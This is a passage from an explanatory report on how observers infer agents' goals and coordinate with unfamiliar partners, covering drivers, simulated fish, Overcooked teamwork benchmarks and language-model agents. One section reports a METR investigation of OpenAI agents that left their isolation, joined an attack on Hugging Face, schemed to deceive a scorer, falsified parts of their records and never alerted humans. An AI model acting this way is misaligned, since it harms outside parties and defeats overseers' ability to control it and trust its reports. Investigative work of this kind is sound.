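Drivers give an observer more variety than the airlines did, because each merge brings together a different pair. They also raise the question of how much each driver cares about the other. Psychologists call this *social value orientation* and often express it as an angle φ. A driver with angle φ is modelled as maximising

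cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

An angle of zero means an agent is selfish and a negative angle means it is spiteful, as with the altruism level that Villin and Dimitrakakis infer. At 45 degrees, the agent weighs its own reward and the other agent's equally.

Wilko Schwarting, Alyssa Pierson and colleagues used this measure in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Their method treats a merge as a game, predicts the equilibrium trajectories for different angles, and estimates each driver's angle from how the car moves. They tested it on NGSIM, a set of traffic recordings from American roads. Accounting for social value orientation reduced the error in predicting human drivers' trajectories by 25 per cent.

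That is a useful gain for a car that has to decide whether to pull out, but it doesn't show that the angle measures kindness, as we can see in the invented merging game from the start of the report. When the safety driver goes, the speed driver gets 3 by going too, and the safety driver gets −3. If the speed driver yields instead, the speed driver gets 1.6 and the safety driver gets 1. A selfish speed driver therefore goes, while one with an angle above about 19 degrees yields because the safety driver's loss outweighs the time saved.

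An observer who sees the driver yield could equally well assume that the driver is selfish and has a weight on progress below 0.625. The two explanations predict different behaviour when yielding would help the other driver but do nothing for safety, as when letting a car out of a side road in stationary traffic. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see the same driver in several such situations. Villin and Dimitrakakis need different partners for the same reason. A car that encounters another driver for six seconds at a slip road can seldom make these observations, though it may not need to distinguish the two explanations to handle that one merge.

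### Fish schools and foraging animals

*Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023) presents a method for inferring what each fish in a school wants from how it moves. The method has to account for the fish's neighbours, which are moving as well. It was demonstrated on simulated fish, so the results don't show what real fish want.

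The demonstrations came from a standard model of schooling, with 25 swimmers moving in three dimensions at a constant speed for 1,000 time steps. Each swimmer turns towards a desired direction set by fixed rules. Wälchli and colleagues then used one neural network to score each combination of what a swimmer senses and does, and another to learn a policy that earns a high score. The scoring network changes so that the demonstrated trajectories score better than those the policy produces, and the policy then learns to earn higher scores. The scoring network changes less than once for every thousand policy updates, to give the policy time to adapt.

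The swimmers reproduced the school's collective behaviour when they used the learned reward. The researchers measured this behaviour by how strongly the school rotated and how closely the swimmers' directions aligned. They also tested the method on three simulated robots whose true rewards they knew. The learned policies earned 95 per cent of the best available reward for two of the robots and 65 per cent for the third, which had more joints to control. Recovering the reward was therefore harder for the more complicated body, even with a single agent.

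All 25 fish had the same reward function, which made the problem easier because data from every fish helped to learn it. The method would need changes to detect that one fish was hungrier or more timid than the rest.

The rules that steered the original swimmers also contained no reward, but the method still recovered one that worked. McGregor and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect this, since every system with inputs and outputs fits some description in terms of goals. A recovered reward can be a good summary of how a school moves without telling us anything about the mind of a fish. For real animals, we would have more reason to trust a recovered reward if it also predicted what they did in a tank of a different shape, or with a predator present.

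Neuroscientists have further evidence because they can record an animal's brain activity while it acts. In *inverse rational control*, researchers assume that an animal does what is best according to its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. They infer both the animal's rewards and that understanding from its behaviour, then work out what the animal should have believed at each moment. If the inference is right, those beliefs should show up in the recordings.

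Zhengwei Wu, Minhae Kwon and colleagues set out this approach in *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (2020). They demonstrated it on a simulated forager controlled by an artificial neural network, where they could compare the inferred beliefs with the network's activity. Like the simulated fish, the forager tests the method but doesn't show how well it predicts a living animal. Still, the approach addresses a weakness of every study in this section so far. Neither Rust nor Liu and Lin could check the inferred reasons against what was happening inside the decision-maker.

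### OpenAI's agents and the scorer they imagined

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done and why. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

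About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Economists have never had a comparable record of an airline's reasoning.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. To find out why they did, the investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons it found, allowing several per agent.

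| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that would score the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they were being tested on | 25 |
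| To help other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' interest in the scorer would be puzzling without their written reasoning. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, but they soon found another way to produce the answers. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days on elaborate schemes to deceive the scorer. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they wanted something other than a good score.

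The transcripts suggest that the agents, having read a paper about the test, mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not included such a check. As with the student who walks past one food truck to look for another, an observer can explain the agents' behavior only by considering what they believed as well as what they wanted.

**Helping the others.** Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. This looks like a high level of altruism in Villin and Dimitrakakis's terms, but an agent that believes it has nothing to lose can be very helpful without being very altruistic. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. One agent with a large budget left hesitated before giving up its run, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero.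 Sacrifice rational."

Other explanations also fit. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. However, agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any that used the others' work without contributing. The investigators did not try to distinguish a wish to help from a habit of cooperating, and the difference might not matter for predicting the next request an agent would accept.

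The evidence on what the agents knew about the rules is clearer. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did. An observer who relied on the agents' stated scruples would have predicted their behaviour badly.

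The investigators picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, and in about 7 per cent of them the agents had falsified parts of the record. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

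The interpretation was less certain. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and assigned the labels in the table, which the investigators did not have time to check closely. They caught it making errors and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

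A model may also act for reasons it doesn't write down, so its written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its aims. There is some reason to take the reasoning seriously here. The agents tried hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. The messages and the choice of projects also support the main finding, since they pointed to the scorer as the reasoning did. The smaller numbers in the table, such as the 21 agents that wanted to help others, are much less reliable.

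OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. METR received free computing credits but no payment, and it acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

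The investigators also could not test the agents in a second environment, because OpenAI had shut down the internal model and restricted access to it. They therefore could not check whether the agents would have behaved differently if told how the scorer worked. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The end of the original run is also missing, because a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably before they had submitted anything for scoring.

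## Experiments with trained agents and unfamiliar partners

Unlike METR's investigators, researchers who train their own agents know the agents' true rewards, because they chose them, and can rerun an experiment as often as they like with any partner.

Much of this research concerns *ad hoc teamwork*, a problem Peter Stone and colleagues set out in 2010, in which an agent has to work well with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on a plan first. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, gives the example of robots from different manufacturers in one warehouse. The agents usually share a known reward, so the newcomer has to work out how its teammates behave, not what they want. Zero-shot coordination is almost the same problem, but some of its methods, such as Other-Play, work best when the designers of both agents use them, whereas in ad hoc teamwork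 the teammate may be a person or anybody's program.

### Training partners for a cooking game

Many of the experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put ingredients in a pot, fetch a plate and deliver the dish, and each delivery earns the pair 20 points. They lose time if they block each other or both fetch plates while the pot is empty.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing this game. They trained a neural network to imitate the players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the imitation as its partner. When paired with real people, this agent scored higher on average than self-play agents, which had trained only with copies of themselves.

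Collecting human games for every new task is slow, and Carroll and colleagues recorded only about 16 games per kitchen. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without any human games. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, trains many self-play agents from different random starting points and saves a copy of each at several stages of training. It then trains one more agent with all the copies as partners. The different starting points produce different conventions, and the partly trained copies stand in for unskilled players. When paired with people, the final agent scored higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

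To get more variety, some later methods train partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with one another, to make each follow a different convention. But a partner can also meet that target by sabotaging the game whenever it detects an unfamiliar partner, which teaches the final agent nothing useful. Newer methods are designed to prevent this.

The final agent usually has a memory, so it can learn to respond differently to a partner who starts by fetching plates than to one who starts with onions. This is a partner model, although nobody designed it and it contains no inferred reward.

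### Choosing among known types

Designers can also give the agent an explicit list of partner types, as in the type-based reasoning that Albrecht and Stone describe. Suppose a kitchen robot's list has two types of cook. A preparer fetches onions 80 per cent of the time and plates 20 per cent, and a server does the reverse. The robot starts by assigning the two types equal probability, and its new partner then fetches two onions in a row. A preparer would do this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a server with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so by Bayes' rule the partner is a preparer with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94 per cent. The robot then calculates the average reward of each of its own actions under these probabilities and takes the action with the highest average, which is probably to fetch a plate.

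*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designers need to know the possible types and supply a policy for each. Suppose the partner strictly alternates between onions and plates, a perfectly predictable pattern that neither supplied policy captures. Each pair of trips has a probability of 0.16 under both types, so the robot keeps returning to 50–50 however long it watches.

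Tisnikar and colleagues infer what the partner is able to do, which is simpler than inferring a whole policy. A person who leaves a bulky box for a robot to carry may be following a plan or may be unable to lift it. The method samples many possible lists of abilities, plans how a team with each list would do the task, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. The robot knows the reward throughout.

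In a simulated household with 20 abilities to infer, the estimates were almost exactly right after five tasks. In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the method still got about a fifth of them wrong. With two of the three types of simulated partner, the robot's intended actions also conflicted with the partner's about as often as before. Several ways of dividing up the cooking were equally good, so the robot could not tell which one its partner would choose, even when it knew the partner's reward and most of its abilities. However, the robot assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs.

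Abilities were harder to infer when the partners were people. Fifteen volunteers each played 15 games with some actions forbidden. The original method compared each game with a single best plan, seldom found a match, and got between 46 and 75 per cent of the abilities wrong, depending on which actions were forbidden. Random guessing would get half of them wrong. When Tisnikar and colleagues compared each game with up to 50 varied plans instead, the error fell to between 27 and 39 per cent. They tested this on recorded games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better estimates would have helped the robot to cook.

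### Partners who can switch conventions

An agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow whatever they do. This wastes an opportunity if the partner could have switched to something better. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) therefore trained an agent to find out what its partner can do.

Loftin and Oliehoek showed that no algorithm learns to cooperate with every adaptive partner. ConventionPlay, which trains in three stages, assumes a narrower set of partners, those that know at least one of a small number of conventions for the task.

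1. Train many agents by self-play, pair each with every other, and group those that score well with the same partners. Each group is treated as a convention.
2. Train a set of adaptable partners. Each practises with agents from a random selection of conventions, always more than one but never all of them.
3. Train the final agent with both the inflexible and the adaptable partners.

The final agent learned to test its partner before settling on an action. In one game, two players had 20 rounds to choose matching actions, and some matches earned more reward than others. When its partner always chose the worst option, the agent kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds, while most other agents switched to that option after one to three. Trying alternatives slightly lowers the agent's reward if the partner can't change, but raises it if the partner can.

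The table gives average scores, out of 100, for the tests in which every convention had a different value. Each comparison is with whichever existing method did best.

| Task | One-convention partners: ConventionPlay | One-convention partners: best other method | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
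| Meeting at one of six landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Assembling an object | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

When conventions differ in value, Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 per cent overall with adaptable partners and loses 0 to 5 per cent with inflexible ones. The gap was widest in the assembly task, where other agents and their partners often waited for each other to commit. The loss with inflexible partners was larger when only some of the ways to assemble the object differed in value, with ConventionPlay scoring 74 and the best other method 81.

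All these agents had a common reward. In an earlier version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents with private rewards. The results of testing a partner would then be harder to interpret, because a partner that refuses to switch might not know the alternative or might prefer what it is doing.

### Helping a partner whose reward is unknown

In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the newcomer knows the reward. Their helper agents must raise the partner's reward without ever seeing it.

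One test uses battles from the video game StarCraft. Some partners are rewarded mostly for keeping their own side healthy, and others for damaging the enemy. A weight sets the balance between these two goals, much as w did for the drivers.

1. Draw many weights at random, and train a stand-in partner for each.
2. Record what the stand-ins do in each situation, along with their weights.
3. Train a helper with the stand-ins. The helper's policy takes the partner's weight as an input, so a single network can play in a range of styles.
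4. When the helper meets an unfamiliar partner, compare the partner's actions with the records to estimate its weight.
5. Feed the estimate into the helper's policy, which needs no further training.

The comparison in step 4 uses *kernel density estimation*, a way of estimating probabilities from the records most similar to the case at hand. Let x be a situation together with the partner's action in it, and let B be a candidate weight. Then

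p(x | B) ∝ Σ K(x, xⱼ) K′(B, Bⱼ) / Σ K′(B, Bⱼ)

where both sums run over the records j, and K and K′ measure similarity, falling towards zero as two items become more different. Suppose stand-ins with weights on damage near 0.7 attacked in eight out of ten similar situations, and those with weights near 0.2 attacked in two out of ten. Seeing the partner attack once is then four times as likely if its weight is near 0.7. Multiplying such probabilities over all the partner's actions, and by a prior, gives a probability for every candidate. Unlike ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, this method solves the forward problems in advance.

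The most probable reward function can favour a different action from the average of all the possible ones. Suppose the weights on damage and health sum to 1, and the observations leave a 40 per cent chance that the weight on damage is 0.6, a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.2, and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.1. Attacking would do 10 units of damage, and retreating would save 10 units of health. With the most probable weight, 0.6, attacking is worth 6 and retreating 4. With the average weight, 0.33, attacking is worth 3.3 and retreating 6.7.

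Zhang and colleagues base their argument on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly adjusts its estimate of an action's long-run value towards the latest reward plus the value of what comes next. If the reward estimates are *unbiased*, their errors average out to zero over many adjustments and the agent learns the best policy. Training can't remove the error if the estimates are always wrong in the same direction. They conclude that using the single most probable reward can't guarantee the best policy.

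The guarantee for their own estimate relies on a result that holds as the numbers of records and observations grow without limit, so the estimate can still be biased after a short encounter. That result also concerns how well the inferred reward predicts the partner's behaviour, so two rewards that lead to the same behaviour would remain indistinguishable. This matters if the helper can do something that the partner never could.

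In a simulated chase, half of the prey were partners with hidden rewards and half were helpers. The hidden rewards combined exploring, avoiding predators, saving energy and individual preferences. When the partners' rewards changed every 20 epochs (blocks of simulated play), the helpers adjusted within 5 to 10 epochs. They also still performed well when the researchers increased the number of reward components from two to six.

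The StarCraft tests used six maps. On the hardest maps, such as one where 27 marines face 30, the method raised the partners' reward by up to 50 per cent. The main comparison was with agents trained for many different rewards but unable to infer which one their current partner had. On an easier map, Zhang and colleagues tried 11 kinds of partner, and their helper did best with nine of them. It averaged 2.31, compared with 2.07 for a helper that always fought aggressively and 1.80 for the best general-purpose agent. The advantage was largest when the partners had mixed styles. With a half conservative, half balanced team, for instance, the helper scored 1.98 and the next best agent scored 1.21.

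The researchers knew the true weights, so they could check the inferred weights directly, and they were usually close. But the researchers had also supplied the components that the weights combine. If a partner had wanted to hold a particular hill, the method would have interpreted this as the nearest mixture of health and damage. The 50 per cent gain is therefore good evidence that estimating a partner's priorities is useful when the possible priorities are known, but not that an agent can discover an aim nobody has thought of.

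### Partners that are still learning

A partner's behaviour may also change because the partner is still learning, even if its reward stays the same. Caliskan and colleagues (2023) used such changes as evidence. They assume that every agent improves its policy in rounds. At the end of each round, the agent computes the long-run value of each action given how everyone has been behaving, then adopts the logit rule based on those values.

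An observer who compares the policies before and after an update can work backwards. If the noise level α is 1 and the agent chooses left 73 per cent of the time after the update, the logit rule implies that left was worth about 1 more than right in the previous round. To get from long-run value to immediate reward, the observer subtracts what the agent expected from later steps. Both parts can be calculated from the old policy π and the new policy π′:

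R(s, a) = α log π′(a | s) + αγ × E[D(π, π′)]

where D measures how much the policy changed in the next state, and E averages over the possible next states and the other agents' actions. The result is the agent's reward averaged over what the others do, and only up to shaping. The agents don't have to be in equilibrium, and the update doesn't even have to improve their rewards, but they do have to learn by this rule.

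Caliskan and colleagues tested the method with two agents on a three-by-three grid. The agents were rewarded for reaching the far corner and for staying close to each other or keeping apart. After ten rounds, the average correlation between inferred and true rewards was between 0.44 and 0.54, depending on the rewards and the measure. Even these modest correlations overstate the method's accuracy, because much of what it recovered was common to two similar reward functions. The inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.57 with the right function and 0.32 to 0.40 with the wrong one.

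Another 2023 paper, *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* by Haochen Wu, Pedro Sequeira and David Pynadath, studies teammates who work out each other's goals as they act. The observer starts with a list of candidate reward profiles and tracks what each teammate would believe about the other over time. It then infers each teammate's reward with a single-agent maximum-entropy method. The method could recover the true rewards in a simulated two-player search-and-rescue task, but its success depended heavily on which profiles were on the list.

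### The benchmarks of 2026

Until recently it was hard to tell which of these methods worked best, because researchers tended to test them with partners they had made themselves and with unequal amounts of computation. *JaxAHT* compares ten methods on five tasks from Overcooked, a foraging game and a small version of Hanabi. The researchers gave competing methods of the same kind equal training budgets and tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task. The test partners include hand-written programs, trained agents and imitations of human players. Each score is a fraction of the best score that any agent has reached with the same partner, so an agent isn't penalized for having an incompetent partner.

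No method was best on every task. Fictitious co-play, from 2021, was among the three strongest, ahead of several methods designed to improve on it. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons were less careful about computation.

The benchmark also tested whether modelling the partner explicitly helps. Two of the methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, build a compact summary of the partner's behaviour and feed it to the policy. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than the same learning algorithm without a summary. In the foraging game, neither method made much difference, and in Hanabi both made the results clearly worse. The summary probably helps in Overcooked because the cooks have to take complementary roles, so the best action depends heavily on the partner. In the other games, the agent's ordinary memory may already capture the relevant information about the partner, and learning the summary may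 interfere with learning to score.

Explicit predictions may also help when the partner is often out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their agent sees only its surroundings and learns to estimate where the partner is and what it will do next. The table gives the agent's scores with 12 partners it had not trained with.

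| Layout | Agent that predicts the hidden partner | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| FC | 25.4 | 24.0 |

The difference on the last layout is well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also used a new way of generating training partners, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the predictions. Their further analyses suggest that both changes helped.

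In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen. An agent can fail with a new partner only because the partner leads it into a situation that never came up in training, such as a plate left on an unusual counter. It might fail in the same situation if it were alone. In 2025, Tobias Gessler and colleagues criticised standard benchmarks for confusing this problem with poor coordination, and introduced OvercookedV2. In the new version, each cook sees only nearby squares, the starting positions are random, and the recipe changes after every delivery, so the cooks need to pass information to each other and adapt.

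*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this game to test agents that are supposed to adapt from experience without further training. One method trains a transformer (the type of network used in language models) on records of other agents gradually learning to work with a partner. In single-agent tasks, a network trained on records of gradual learning can improve in the same way on a new task. The training data covered 80 partners and about 150 million steps. The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, and each followed a fixed policy.

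| Method | Average score, new partners in familiar kitchens | Average score, new partners in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating other agents' learning | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Predicting an expert's next action | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Learning to maximise reward from the records | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Acting at random | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of the methods clearly beat random actions, and in new kitchens all three did worse on average. Their scores also stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner. Jing and colleagues tried showing the agents their partner's actions, giving them longer histories and using larger networks. Some of these changes raised some scores, but none made the agents adapt reliably.

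The averages combine very different partners. On four of the six familiar kitchens, even the random agent scored 35 to 40 with the most self-sufficient family of partners, because those partners could do the cooking alone. With the least helpful family, the trained agents mostly scored zero. In one kitchen they scored −18 and −23 while the random agent scored 0, which suggests that they were delivering the wrong dishes. These are raw scores, so a zero doesn't show how much a well-adapted agent could have scored with the same partner. The test partners were also unusually different from the training partners, which had all learned by reinforcement. The test partners all followed hand-written rules, and a person would be different from both groups.

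## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the Overcooked benchmarks learned to work with partners through many practice games. A language model can join a team without practice, and its user can ask it what its partner will do next. The effect of asking varies widely between experiments. Asking improved coordination with people in a simple repeated game, but made agents fail more often in a simulated household.

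### Predicting a partner without adapting

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten-round games against one another, simple programs and people. In one game, two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but they prefer different ones. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7, and if both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People who play this game repeatedly often alternate between the two options.

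In one experiment, GPT-4 played a ten-round game with a program that alternated between two options, starting with football, which GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose football every time, so it matched its partner in only five rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating too. Rewording the game and relabelling the options made no difference.

GPT-4 was able to predict the program's moves. When the researchers also asked it to predict the next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards, and when it only watched the game, it did so from the third. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, predicting a partner, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting to one. GPT-4 showed literal but not functional theory of mind in this game.

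Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move and reason from that prediction before choosing its own. With this prompting, GPT-4 coordinated better, including with people, who became more likely to believe they were playing with another person.

Better predictions do not make an agent more cooperative if it can gain by exploiting them. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in which two players who cooperate get 8 points each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10. They told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It began to cooperate when they told it that players sometimes make mistakes.

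These games are evidence that a model can predict another agent's moves without adapting its own, but they are weaker evidence that current models would fail in the same way, because GPT-4 dates from 2023.

### When both agents predict each other

The alternating program was easy to predict because it made no predictions about GPT-4. Mu and colleagues studied pairs in which both agents might reason about each other. They built agents from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model and fixed each agent's order of reasoning at 0, 1 or 2.

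In the simplest game, two agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and each get 5 points whenever they choose differently. Every game begins after a round in which both chose the same option, say A. An agent of order 0 expects its partner to repeat its last choice, so it moves to B. An agent of order 1 expects its partner to move to B, so it stays with A. An agent of order 2 expects its partner to stay with A, so it moves to B. A pair with orders 0 and 1 therefore chooses differently in every round, while two agents of order 1 both choose A in every round.

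The table shows each pair's average score out of 75 over 30 games. With longer memory, the agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option so far. The last column shows how many steps the same kinds of pair took to deliver a soup in Overcooked, where 100 steps counted as a failure.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, remembering one round | Points, longer memory | Steps to deliver a soup |
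|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 49 to 51 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16 to 22 | 95 to 99 |

The mismatched pairs scored below the 37.5 points that two agents would have averaged by tossing coins, even though both agents in each pair had the same reward and no reason to conceal anything.

Mu and colleagues designed two versions of an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. One assumes whichever order has predicted the partner with the fewest errors. The other gives each order a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by 0.37 after every error, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. If orders 0 and 2 have each been wrong twice and order 1 never, the weights are 0.14, 0.14 and 1, so the agent assumes order 1 about 79 per cent of the time.

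Both versions scored between 70 and 75 with partners of a fixed order. But when two adaptive agents played each other, those that followed the best record scored 0. They started from the same assumption and revised it in the same way, so they kept making the same choice. The agents that picked at random scored 68 with one round of memory and 64 with longer memory, because they eventually made different choices by chance.

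Matching orders mattered less when the researchers added a third option and made the models' answers more random. The mismatched pairs then scored 35 to 66, and the matched pairs 46 to 74. Choosing at random would score 50. The researchers made both changes at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

### A robot and a simulated human at home

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict*, tested prediction in a more complicated setting. A robot and a simulated human, both controlled by language models, did household tasks such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. They knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and they could not discuss their plans. The researchers switched three things on or off, which gave eight conditions:

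- Each agent could see what its partner was doing, such as picking up an apple, and what its partner could currently see.
- The agents pooled what they knew about the positions and states of objects.
- Each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The first two applied only while the agents were in the same room. The researchers ran every condition with four models on the same 1,000 tasks. The table shows the percentage of effort that was unnecessary when the agents neither pooled nor predicted anything, and the percentage of tasks they completed with and without prediction.

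| Model | Wasted effort: partner hidden, then visible | Success with neither kind of information: no prediction, then prediction | Success with both kinds: no prediction, then prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.3, 58.5 | 60.9, 55.0 | 62.3, 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 39.4, 36.5 | 76.0, 72.9 | 77.5, 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3, 33.0 | 80.4, 76.0 | 81.1, 78.6 |
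| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2, 28.1 | 82.3, 75.2 | 82.4, 80.0 |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. Pooling knowledge about objects mainly saved time, shortening tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek. Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. In the remaining comparison, the smallest model pooled knowledge without seeing its partner, and its success rate rose from 54.3 to 56.2 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

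Each condition was run only once, so a difference of two or three points in a single comparison is weak evidence. The consistency of the results across the 16 comparisons is stronger evidence. If prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0005. However, the comparisons were not fully independent, since they used the same tasks and only four models.

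The predictions were often wrong. Agents with both kinds of information correctly named the type of action (such as picking something up) between 34 and 56 per cent of the time. Even these figures overstate the agents' accuracy at prediction, because naming what the partner was already doing also counted as correct. When only the partner's next action counted, the best score in any of these conditions was 35 per cent.

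Agents that made predictions also wasted less effort in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may leave a job undone because it wrongly expects its partner to do it, but their experiment did not test this directly.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Choices | Models | Who predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Two options, chosen at the same time | GPT-4 | The model, in games with people | Better coordination |
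| Mu and colleagues | Two options, and some movement and cooking tasks | Llama 3.3 | One agent or both | Depends on the partner's order |
| Szlatincsán and colleagues | Many household actions of different lengths | Four models | Both agents | Lower success in 15 of 16 comparisons |

Differences in prediction accuracy probably explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4 had to predict which of two options came next in a simple pattern. A household agent had to choose among 9 or 14 types of action, then say which object or piece of furniture was involved. As the left-right game showed, a prediction that is right fairly often can still lead to worse choices than ignoring it. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. As its robot received more information, its accuracy rose from 28 to 49 per cent, and the drop in performance from using predictions shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points. But the two Llama models'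 results did not fit, and the researchers did not vary accuracy separately from the other information.

Another possible reason is that both household agents were predicting. In Mu and colleagues' cooking task, a pair with one order-1 and one order-0 agent took 44 steps, whereas two order-1 agents took 96. Two household agents might likewise each leave the same job to the other. Nobody has tested this by having only one of them predict.

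Switching prediction on in the household study also made the prompt longer and added a description of everything the partner could do. Either change might have distracted the models. The study did not include a control condition with the longer prompt but no request for a prediction, which would have separated the effects of these changes from the effect of predicting.

Differences between models alone are a less likely explanation, since Mu and colleagues used a close relative of one of the models tested on household tasks. But none of the studies ran the same model with the same prompt on both kinds of task, so this explanation is also untested.

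The household agents could also react to what had happened, whereas a player in a simultaneous game must choose a move before seeing the other's. Prediction helps less if an agent can wait and watch. But the household actions often lasted many steps, so a prediction could go out of date while the agent was still acting on it.

### Changing plans when the partner does

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of outdated plans. Its agent uses a language model to choose its next job in an Overcooked-style kitchen, and a separate program to track which job its partner is doing. The program updates the probability of each job based on the partner's movements, much as the kitchen robot did with its two types of cook.

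Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.9 to the partner chopping and 0.1 to it washing up. The partner then steps towards the sink, which it would do with probability 0.05 if it were chopping and 0.8 if it were washing up. The probability of washing up rises to 0.64. Before this update, the program checks how likely the step was under its previous best guess. If the step was very unlikely, and the guess had been stable and confident, the program interrupts the agent's current job and prompts the language model for a new plan.

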